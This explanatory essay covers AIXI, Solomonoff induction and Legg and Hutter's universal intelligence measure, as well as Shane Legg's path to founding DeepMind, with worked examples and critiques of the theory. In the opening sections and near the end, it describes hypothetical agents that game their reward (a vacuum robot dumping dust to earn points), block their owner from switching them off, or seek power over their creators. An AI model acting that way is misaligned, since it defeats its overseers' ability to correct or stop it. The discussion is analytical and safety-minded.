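# Universal intelligence, AIXI and the founding view of AGI risk at DeepMind

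## Who connects AIXI to DeepMind, and what claim does the connection test?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an artificial agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer program could describe. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, published it in 2000. No machine can run it, because it requires unlimited computing power, and researchers have mostly used it to think about what a machine far more intelligent than people would be like. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that makes the Gemini models, builds neural networks, which have to run on real hardware and learn from data. Shane Legg connects the two. He wrote his doctoral thesis on AIXI under Hutter, finished it in 2008, and founded DeepMind two years later with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

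Legg also thought that superintelligent machines might be very dangerous. His career has therefore become a test case in an argument about the history of AI safety: why many of the people who worried about AI early on paid so little attention to the technology that later produced it. The argument relies on half a dozen terms, all of which can be explained using a household appliance as an example.

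### Agents, rewards and a robot vacuum cleaner

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to learn its way around a flat. Its control program is the agent. The environment is everything beyond the robot's sensors and motors, including the rooms, the furniture, the crumbs, the cat, and the people who live there and can switch the robot off. Many times a second, the agent sends out an action, such as a turn to the left, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. In this example, the maker has set the reward at one point for every gram of dust that passes a sensor in the intake.

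Reinforcement learning is the family of methods by which an agent learns from that number. The vacuum cleaner isn't told where the dirt is, so it tries different moves, and the program shifts toward those that points tended to follow. Reward often comes late. Crossing a clean corridor earns nothing for ten seconds but may lead to the kitchen, so the agent has to learn to value the corridor for the reward it can reach from there. Reward maximization means choosing actions to get the largest expected sum of reward over time, even when another action would earn the next point sooner.

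The agent can store what it has learned in a neural network. The network takes in numbers from the camera, and each layer multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the results on. The last layer produces, for instance, an estimate of how much dust each possible move will bring. Training adjusts the weights after an error so that the next estimate is a little closer. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers, which work out their own representations from data. A layer may come to respond to table legs, for example, although no programmer described one. Neural networks and reinforcement learning are separate inventions. Many networks learn from labelled examples without any reward, and a reinforcement learner in a very small flat could use a table listing every square of the floor instead of a network.

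"Utility maximizer" is a more abstract term, meaning an agent that has a fixed ranking of outcomes and chooses whatever it expects to score highest on that ranking. The term applies however the agent was built and whether or not it learns. An agent that maximizes reward is one kind of utility maximizer, since "more total reward is better" is itself a ranking of outcomes. The agent's behavior depends heavily on which ranking it has. A vacuum cleaner that ranks outcomes by floor cleanliness has nothing left to do once the floor is clean. One that ranks them by total points from its dust sensor can do better by emptying its bag onto the carpet and starting over. If it can also predict that the owner will then switch it off, it can raise its expected total further by keeping the owner away from the switch. Some people who worry about superintelligent machines think the real problem is roughly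 like this.

Reinforcement learning does not automatically produce such an agent. A vacuum cleaner trained with points in one flat may learn only habits that happened to earn points there, and no ranking of outcomes that it would pursue in another flat.

### What AIXI adds

AIXI is an agent in the vacuum cleaner's situation, but without any practical limits. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), begins its account with the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s studied how to predict the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, weighs every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. It only makes predictions, and Legg illustrates it with cases where the forecast doesn't affect what happens next, namely the movement of the planets and the stock market for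 an investor too poor to move prices.

Hutter extended Solomonoff induction from prediction to action by combining it with sequential decision theory. The resulting agent, AIXI, predicts what each course of action would lead to and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Legg illustrates this with chess, where a player watches the opponent but also makes moves. He points out that AIXI does not need game theory's usual assumption that the other player plays optimally. It also does not need reinforcement learning's usual assumption that the present state holds everything relevant to the future, so it can handle cases where the agent must remember something it no longer observes, such as having seen a closed door open.

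Hutter proved that agents of this type come to behave optimally in every setting where a completely general agent can do so at all. On the strength of that, Legg treats AIXI as a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent. He is quick to add that it solves nothing in practice. People had tried to scale the theory down to something a computer could run, and by 2008 mainstream AI had adopted none of the results. The notice of his thesis defence, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), described the main use of AIXI as a tool for studying very intelligent machines and some of their limitations. (USI is the Italian-language university in Lugano, Switzerland.)

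### The people

Hutter earned a doctorate in particle physics in Munich in 1996 and joined the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA), near Lugano, in 2000. He later became a professor at the Australian National University and then a senior researcher at DeepMind, his former student's company.

Hassabis, a Londoner and a strong chess player as a boy, took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London in 2009 with a thesis on episodic memory. He ran DeepMind from its founding until August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he was giving up the post of chief executive to become chairman of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

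Suleyman, the third founder, is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, a competitor. In a September 2026 interview (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*), he called on the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety. He also dismissed an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity as "not really a helpful frame".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher and writer, cofounded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000. The small nonprofit, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, worked on "Friendly AI", a superintelligent AI designed from the start to be safe for humanity. It gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work. Yudkowsky had no part in DeepMind's management.

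### Legg before DeepMind

Legg grew up in New Zealand and encountered this theory before AIXI had that name. His 1996 master's thesis at the University of Auckland was titled *Solomonoff Induction*. In the late 1990s he went to New York to work for Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose startup, Webmind, was trying to build a machine that could think as broadly as a person.

Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI at the human level and beyond, and could not settle on a title. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas, and Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", implied that everybody else's systems were weak, and philosophers already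 used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Some years later Goertzel learned that another researcher, Mark Gubrud, had used Legg's phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. But the term spread from Legg's suggestion, through Goertzel's book and the community around it. AGI now usually means an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can.

Most of AIXI's readers also came from that community. Legg wrote in 2008 that the theory was not widely known among academics, though it had caught the imagination of people interested in AGI, and that there was some confusion about it even among them. By then he had spent about four years at IDSIA on grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation. He thanked the foundation and remarked that many funders would not support this sort of research. His thesis has chapters on the definition of intelligence,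 AIXI, a formal measure of intelligence, and the limits of agents that a computer can run. Legg also worked on algorithms that he could run himself, and one chapter tests a new rule for temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that corrects each prediction of future reward using the next prediction.

### Dates

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Hutter publishes his first account of AIXI, an idea that Legg dates to the late 1990s, and joins IDSIA. |
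| 2005 | Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* sets out the theory in full. |
| 2008 | On 17 June Legg defends his thesis in Lugano, and the university accepts it. |
| 2009 | Legg is at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London, where he and Hassabis meet. |
| 2010 | Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman found DeepMind in London. |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind. |
| 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. |
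| 2026 | In September Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute, with Legg as managing editor. |

Legg is still at DeepMind, as Chief AGI Scientist. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that he leads the DeepMind Institute with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. The institute is a forum for essays on AGI by researchers inside and outside Google. The three men's opening essay lists "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" among its concerns, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Legg told the *Financial Times* in the same week that AI capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls. He also thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI, and he found it "worth considering" a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the release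 of the most advanced models.

### The framing claim

Legg's career is a test of the claim that people worried about AI risk kept away from deep learning because they pictured a future AI as a utility maximizer. According to this claim, thinking of AI this way drew them toward decision theory and proofs about ideal agents, and made neural networks look like the wrong thing to study.

The vacuum cleaner's ranking of outcomes doesn't involve layers or weights, so someone who believes the danger lies in the ranking may see little reason to look inside the network.

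Legg looks like a counterexample because he saw advanced AI as a dangerous utility maximizer and still turned to neural networks. The agent at the centre of his thesis only maximizes reward, so it is about as pure a utility maximizer as anyone has described. He was afraid of what a superintelligent machine might do. The thesis's closing chapter has a section on whether building intelligent machines is a good idea, and in 2023 he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI among the world's priorities. By 2009 he expected such machines to come from neural networks and reinforcement learning, and his company then focused on these methods.

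Legg made his choice some three years before the 2012 ImageNet contest, a yearly competition in image recognition, where a deep network beat its rivals by a wide margin. Deep learning won over most AI researchers only after that result. The timing matters because someone who worried about AI and took up neural networks in 2016 was going along with the rest of the field, so their choice is little evidence of how the utility-maximizer picture affects people.

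The stronger version of the claim covers everyone who held the picture, and the weaker version covers only most of them. A single career would count more against the stronger version. That career can at least be compared with those of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at SIAI, who knew AIXI and shared Legg's worry about superintelligence but did not bet on neural networks.

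## How do AIXI and the universal intelligence measure work?

AIXI combines a rule for learning from evidence with a rule for choosing actions. The universal intelligence measure uses the same mathematics to score other agents by how much reward they would collect across all the environments a computer could simulate. Both must assign a weight to every possible environment before the agent has seen anything, and most arguments about the theory are about those weights.

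### Weighing every program

Any set of observations fits more than one explanation. Legg gives the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 as an example. Most people expect 9 next, since these are the odd numbers. But the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also produces 1, 3, 5, 7, and its next value is 33. The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits what one has seen. William of Ockham, a medieval friar, gave his name to the advice to prefer the simplest. Solomonoff found a way to follow both of them at once, starting from Bayes' rule:

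P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here h is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(h), the prior, is how probable h seemed before the data came in. P(D | h) is how probable the data would be if h were true. P(D) is the average of P(D | h) over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The result, P(h | D), is how probable h is given the data.

Suppose a coin is fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and each possibility has a prior of 1/3. It then lands heads four times, which rules out the two-tailed coin. A two-headed coin was certain to do this and a fair coin had a 1 in 16 chance, so the probability is now 16/17 that the coin is two-headed and 1/17 that it is fair. To predict the fifth toss, a Bayesian averages the chance of heads for each coin, weighted by these probabilities, rather than using only the likelier coin. The probability of heads is therefore 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2 = 33/34.

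The rule has nothing to say about where the priors come from, and with little data they matter a lot. Solomonoff's answer was to treat computer programs as the hypotheses and to derive the priors from their lengths. Imagine a computer that can run any program (theorists call it a universal Turing machine) and feed it random coin flips as its program. A particular program p that is ℓ(p) bits long comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), because each further bit halves the chance. The probability that the output begins with some string x is then

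M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

A C program that prints 1s forever takes one short line. A program that prints the digits of π is at least ten times as long, so the endless sequence of 1s has a far higher prior probability.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x. It depends on which universal machine serves as the reference, but switching machines changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits. This is because any universal machine can run a translator for any other, and the translator's length is the same for every x.

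Hypotheses have complexities too. If ν (nu) is a rule that gives probabilities to sequences, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the rule. That leads to a second version of Solomonoff's prior, which agrees with M up to a constant factor and is the one that AIXI needs:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x), summed over all the rules ν

The mixture ξ (xi) is a weighted average of the forecasts of every rule that a program can specify. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable rule μ (mu) generates the sequence, ξ's forecasts converge very fast to the true probabilities. The expected squared difference between ξ's probability for the next bit and the true one, summed over the whole infinite sequence, is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 for each bit of μ's complexity. For a process with a 100-bit description, the total never exceeds 35. The proof depends on the mixture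 including μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), which ensures that the probability ξ assigns to any outcome is at least that fraction of the true probability.

### Adding actions

In each cycle t, AIXI sends an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept xₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. Formally, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept after any history of actions and percepts. For the robot vacuum cleaner, the rule for the flat might give a 90% chance that a left turn in the corridor is followed by a view of the kitchen door and no dust.

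"As much reward as possible" is ambiguous unless we specify how much later rewards count. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with one that earns 0.1 for 90 cycles, while it looks for something better, and 1 in every cycle after that. After 100 cycles the steady agent has earned 50 and the searcher 19. After 1,000 cycles the totals are 500 and 919. Hutter therefore multiplies the reward in cycle t by a discount γₜ (gamma), and requires the discounts to have a finite sum. If each discount is a fixed fraction of the one before it, the searcher earns more discounted reward only when that fraction is above about 0.991.

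An agent that knew the true rule μ could find its best action by brute calculation. A general agent doesn't know μ, so Hutter did what Solomonoff had done and put the mixture in its place. AIXI's action in cycle t is

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(xₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) × ξ(xₜ…xₘ | history, aₜ…aₘ)

This equation is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the mixture again, but over environments instead of sequences. It is the probability of the percepts from xₜ to xₘ if the agent takes the actions from aₜ to aₘ, averaged over all the environments by weight. Each environment began with weight 2^(−K) and has gained or lost weight depending on how well its forecasts fitted the history. The factor before it is the discounted reward in that possible future. Each Σ sums over the percepts that might arrive in one cycle, and each max picks the best action for a cycle,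 given what the agent would have seen by then. The arg max at the front returns the best action itself instead of its value. The final cycle is m, and in the full definition m grows without limit.

So the vacuum cleaner would consider every sequence of moves it could make and everything that might happen in response, in every flat or other environment that a program could describe. Then it would make one move, such as turning left, look at the next camera image and start again. It would also experiment, because a move that brings no immediate reward can still score well if it reveals where the dust is. How much it would experiment depends heavily on the weights.

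### Hutter's theorems and their limits

AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Legg admits that this is a weak guarantee by itself, because all general agents could still usually do badly.

The convergence theorem is stronger. It applies to an AIXI-style agent whose mixture covers a given class of environments. If some single agent can learn, in every environment of the class, to do as well as an expert who knew the environment from the start, then the AIXI-style agent does too. Legg spent a chapter of his thesis working out where this condition holds. It holds, for instance, for sequence prediction and for many standard problems in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes.

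AIXI can fail when mistakes are permanent. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to a heaven with plentiful reward and the other to a hell with none, and the agent can't leave either. AIXI, like any agent that hasn't been told which door is which, can only guess.

Even where AIXI converges, it can be slow. Suppose one of 1,024 buttons gives a reward and the rest do nothing. Describing the right button takes only about 10 bits, and a predictor's total error would grow in proportion to those 10 bits. An agent that has to find the button by trial and error may need about a thousand attempts, roughly 2^10. No general agent can avoid this. Legg called the lack of good results about speed a significant weakness of the theory.

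AIXI is also incomputable, so no computer could run it, however powerful. Establishing K(x) requires checking that no shorter program produces x, but some shorter programs will still be running when one checks. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which of them will ever stop. Writing a 500-bit program that produces x proves that K(x) is at most 500 bits, but there is no general way to prove that it isn't 400. The weights in AIXI's equation have the same problem. Computable agents can only approximate AIXI, and Legg proved limits on how general a computable predictor can be.

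### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter then turned the theory around. They had an agent that they considered optimally intelligent, so they used its mathematics to define intelligence. They presented the result at journal length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and it takes up chapter 4 of Legg's thesis. Their informal definition, distilled from dozens of others, is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

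Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, and Υ (upsilon) is its score. The rewards define the agent's goals, and the measure includes all computable environments. Without discounts, AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction.

Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in each environment to 1. Without a limit, an agent that earned 0.1 in every cycle forever and one that earned 0.9 would both have infinite totals, so their totals couldn't be used to rank them. Discounting future rewards would solve that, but the measure would then depend on the choice of discounts. With the limit, each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time, and since the sum covers all computable environments, it includes some that give most of their reward early and others that give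 it late.

Legg describes one such environment, a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but the agent slides down in the next cycle, and sliding down in cycle k gives 2^(−k). Over the first two cycles, resting twice gives a total of 3/64, while climbing and then sliding gives 1/4. An agent that looks only one cycle ahead stays at the bottom forever, and one that looks two cycles ahead climbs. The rewards shrink fast enough that no agent can collect more than 1 in total.

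To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, and two agents. One is a specialist that succeeds only in C, and the other is a generalist that gets some reward in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1 | 0.2 |

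The specialist's total is 1/64, or about 0.016. The generalist gets 0.3 from A, 0.0625 from B and 0.003 from C, for a total of about 0.366. A perfect score in C adds very little because C is complex.

Legg's real-life example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. He reasoned that it would score lower than a trivial program that can only learn to continue the sequences 0000… and 1111…, because the measure puts great emphasis on solving simple problems. Deep Blue can't solve problems like these, which are much simpler than chess. Legg conceded that most people's intuition would be the reverse.

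### A different reference machine

If C takes 1 bit and A takes 6 on a different reference machine, the specialist's total becomes 0.5 and the generalist's falls to about 0.172, most of it now from C. This reverses their ranking, although neither the agents' behavior nor the environments have changed.

K changes by only a fixed number of bits, but that does little to limit the change in scores here. The swap changed K by just 5 bits each for A and C, which is tiny for a program thousands of bits long. But K is in an exponent, so a 5-bit change multiplied the specialist's score by 32.

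Legg knew that changing the reference machine could alter the ranking of agents. He expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as people used only simple reference machines. He also passed on the neuroscientist Peter Dayan's suggestion that an agent keep its memory from one test environment to the next so that it could adapt to the test's bias.

Others showed that the problem was more serious. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, presented at a 2009 conference on AGI, proved that for any environment, one can build a machine on which that environment almost entirely determines an agent's score. The machine assigns the environment the one-bit program "1" and requires the other useful programs to begin with a long row of zeros. The favored environment then has weight 1/2, and the combined weight of the rest can be made as small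 as one likes. Hibbard concluded that the measure needs some restriction on the machine, and proposed basing it on an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, since people use such languages to describe the physical world.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further and showed that the choice of universal Turing machine can ruin AIXI itself. (Jan Leike was then Hutter's doctoral student.) Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". Suppose the vacuum cleaner's prior gives about 99% of its weight to a world that looks exactly like the ordinary one as long as it circles its charger, but where it gets zero reward forever once it leaves the circle. The ordinary mixture gets the remaining 1% or so. Leaving the circle is then worth at most about 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. If the expected value of circling is higher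 than that, the vacuum cleaner keeps circling. It never corrects its belief about leaving, because it could only get evidence against that belief by leaving.

A pure predictor can't get stuck in this way because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data gradually correct a bad prior. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. It learns to predict the rewards of its own behavior correctly, but it may never find out what rewards other actions would bring. Leike and Hutter point out that with a dogmatic prior, AIXI could end up getting only every third bit right in a prediction game where random guessing gets half of them.

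They also built an "indifference prior" for agents with a fixed lifespan, which scrambles the agent's actions so thoroughly that the agent rates them all as equally good. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), added a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, from taking any action.

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the measure's lowest possible value. If the universal Turing machine that defines the measure is chosen to favor a particular policy instead, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible value.

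Pareto optimality doesn't separate good agents from bad ones either, because every agent is Pareto optimal. For any agent and any rival, there is a computable environment where, from the first time the two act differently, the agent's choice earns a reward of 1 forever and the rival's earns 0 forever. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good as the agent in every environment. The convergence theorem still holds for narrower classes of environments, but it doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no agent can meet its condition there. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

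Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such machines are unnatural choices, but no one has managed to define "natural". One could require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one, but the result would then depend on which standard machine was used. The dogmatic machine is also fairly close to the ordinary one, since with ε at 1% it needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

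One remedy for AIXI's own failure is to make it explore more than its prior would lead it to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Tor Lattimore, another student of Hutter's, had already designed an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the optimum on any reference machine. But Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right standard. BayesExp has to try things that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap, where even the best possible behavior earns almost no reward.

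Earlier agents with proofs of optimality were all model-based, meaning that they keep explicit models of their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, the first model-free agent proven to eventually come within any chosen margin of optimal behavior in this general setting. The paper also proves this for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, without the special assumptions that earlier work needed.

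Hutter still defends the ideal. His textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls AIXI the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, describe universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and as theoretically well understood. Calling AIXI well understood is fair if that includes understanding how it can fail.

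### Simplicity, luck and prior knowledge

Other critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. No-free-lunch theorems show that no learner beats any other on average if all possible worlds count equally. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with functions that turn each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in that range. Suppose someone has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and exactly one nineteenth of them turn 0 into 0, the same share as for every other possible output. The guess that every number gives itself is no better supported than any other function that fits, unless one favors some functions from the start.

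Some critics took this to mean that a universal measure of intelligence was impossible. Legg replied that the theorem needs equal weights and his measure doesn't use them. That is correct, but the unequal weights then have to be justified. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a no-free-lunch result for a version of the measure with finite environments. According to his earlier conference paper, all agents tie when environments of the same size count equally and no environment ever returns to an earlier state. He concluded that a useful measure must favor environments in which the past is a guide to the future. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, argued that a universal bias toward compressible data can succeed on every problem of interest.

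*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments in Legg and Hutter's measure but rejects the use of Ockham's razor to favor simpler ones. Legg defended this bias by arguing that a measure should reward good judgment over luck. He imagined a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks a player "Yes or no?". Answering "yes" wins the note and "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, and the man shoots him, as he had planned all along. A player who was not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg wanted the sensible player to score higher on average, which requires giving more weight to environments where simple patterns continue.

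Hibbard questioned whether the universal intelligence measure should give shorter programs more weight. Solomonoff's theory favors shorter programs as explanations of data, but the measure uses programs as environments that test an agent. Hibbard argued that longer programs pose harder tests, so perhaps they should count for more. Legg had already argued that complexity and difficulty are different, since a very complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. This weakens Hibbard's objection but doesn't fully answer it, because environments with only complex solutions must themselves be fairly complex, and the measure gives them tiny weights.

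Ebtekar and his coauthors have the most developed recent answer to the problem of the reference machine. They measure simplicity relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the predictor already has access to, rather than absolutely. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but for someone who knows the play, the words "text of Hamlet" are enough to specify it. Ebtekar and his coauthors prove that a rival can beat Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point only to the extent that the rival's own code already contains information about the data. This makes dependence on a starting point look more like an ordinary fact about learners than a defect. But the theorem is about prediction, so it doesn't help an agent whose prior deters it from exploring.

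François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network software, made a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task reflects built-in knowledge and training as well as intelligence, so a developer with unlimited built-in knowledge or training to give a system can achieve any level of skill. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and the amount of experience it has had.

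The universal measure captures some of this, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in and can't recover any reward it misses while learning. But the measure doesn't penalize built-in knowledge. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could score well by memorizing AIXI's actions for some number of initial cycles, as long as later rewards count for little. Such an agent has hardly any intelligence in Chollet's terms.

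Legg had faced a similar objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that seems intelligent because it looks up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg answered, "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". He cared about what a machine could do. That makes sense for someone who worries about very capable machines, since a machine that used a table to outmaneuver people would be just as dangerous. Chollet's measure is more useful for a researcher who wants to know whether a new learning method is any good.

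Neither K nor the measure is computable, so a practical test can only approximate the score. Legg and Veness worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), soon after DeepMind's founding.

### What the theory leaves open

AIXI doesn't have to choose which patterns to look for, because it has a program for every pattern and the time to run them all. A real robot vacuum cleaner has to turn a few million pixels into something like "chair leg, half a meter ahead" before it hits the chair, and AIXI's equation doesn't show how. Legg suggested replacing K with complexity measures that also count running time, which would at least be computable. Hutter and colleagues approximate AIXI with an efficient method for predicting sequences and a planner that samples possible futures instead of searching them all. Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence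 that today's leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. If they do, their developers achieved this by training large neural networks rather than by starting from the theory.

The equation also puts AIXI outside its world, as a mind that no event in the environment can damage or alter.

The other gap is the reward, which in the model comes from the environment. Legg acknowledged that the physical universe doesn't provide rewards. He wrote that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. He also recognized that an agent with full control of its own reward would give itself the maximum forever, and compared this to a human taking a perfect drug. Some critics said that an agent unable to choose its goals wasn't really intelligent. Legg replied that people probably want to choose machines' goals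 themselves, but the theory doesn't explain how they should do so.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's reward signal with a utility function that assigns a value to each possible history of actions and percepts, so the agent's goal can be something other than total reward. They do this partly for safety, citing an argument that AIXI's drive for reward would lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose. Others had already suggested particular utility functions for agents like AIXI, and Wyeth and Hutter define a general class that covers them.

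This exposes a problem that was easy to miss with rewards. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output partway through, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so the probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. The usual interpretation treats the missing probability as a chance of death. Suppose one action yields 1 per cycle, and another yields 2 but has a 50% chance each time of killing the agent before the 2 arrives. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the first action is worth 1 and always choosing the second is worth 2/3.

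Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. On this interpretation, a hypothesis stops giving predictions and the agent has no idea what comes next. They work out what the agent should do if it then assumes the worst. When rewards can be zero but never negative, this gives the same values as the death interpretation, because the worst outcome is no further reward. With other utility functions, the values can differ. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that they have no independent argument for pessimism.

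Some utility functions have no best policy. If pressing a button for the first time in cycle t is worth 1 − 1/t, it is always better to wait one more cycle, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference. Suitably discounted preferences for clean floors and for points from a dust sensor both meet this condition, so it doesn't separate good goals from bad ones.

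## What did Legg's 2008 thesis conclude about building such machines and about their danger?

No computer can run AIXI, but a program that closely approximated it would still be extraordinarily capable. Much of the second half of Legg's thesis is about whether anyone could write one. Legg observes that every practical method derived from AIXI or Solomonoff induction had been "a mere shadow" of the theory, and asks whether researchers had missed something or had run into a mathematical barrier. In chapter 5 he proves that there is a barrier. In chapter 7 he considers how people might build intelligent machines anyway, and what could happen if they did.

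### The sequence that defeats a predictor

Chapter 5 deals only with prediction, because an agent must predict its rewards to plan for them. A predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data. His definition of learning a sequence is also lenient, since the predictor only has to stop making mistakes eventually, even if nobody can tell when it has made its last one.

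By this standard, some very short programs can learn very complicated sequences. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if a million random bits come first. Another short program learns every sequence that eventually repeats, by trying repeating blocks until one fits. But no program, however long, can learn every sequence a computer can produce.

No program can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any predictor p, we can construct a sequence of bits by always writing the opposite of p's guess. If p guesses 0 before it has seen anything, the sequence starts with 1. The predictor is wrong every time, yet a computer can easily produce the sequence by running p and flipping its answers. Predictors that give probabilities have the same problem. The sequence can always continue with the bit to which p assigns the lower probability, and then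 p does no better than a coin toss.

The sequence that defeats p is also hardly more complex than p. A program that produces it needs only a copy of p and some instructions for flipping, so if those instructions take c bits, the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is at most K(p) + c. Now suppose that p learns every computable sequence with a complexity of n bits or less. It doesn't learn the flipped sequence, so the complexity of that sequence must be more than n. Therefore

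n < K(p) + c

By Theorem 5.3.3 of Legg's thesis, a predictor that learns all sequences up to a complexity of n bits must have a complexity of roughly n bits or more. For example, if a predictor takes 300 bits to describe and flipping each of its predictions takes another 20, the predictor must fail on the flipped sequence, which has a complexity of at most 320 bits.

Predictors of about that minimum size do exist. Some number h of the programs of n bits or less write endless sequences. A predictor with h built in could run all the programs of n bits or less side by side until h of them had written one bit more than it had observed so far. It would then copy its guess from one of those h programs whose output matched the observations. After enough bits, only the endless programs get that far, and the guesses are always right. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of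 the predictor adds a fixed amount. But nobody has a general way to find h. If a short program could compute it, the predictor would be short too, which the theorem rules out.

Legg had published most of these results in 2006, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. He concluded that there isn't one, at least among theories that a computer can apply. A complete recipe for making predictions is itself a predictor, so a very general recipe must be complicated. Solomonoff induction can be both general and elegant only because it is incomputable.

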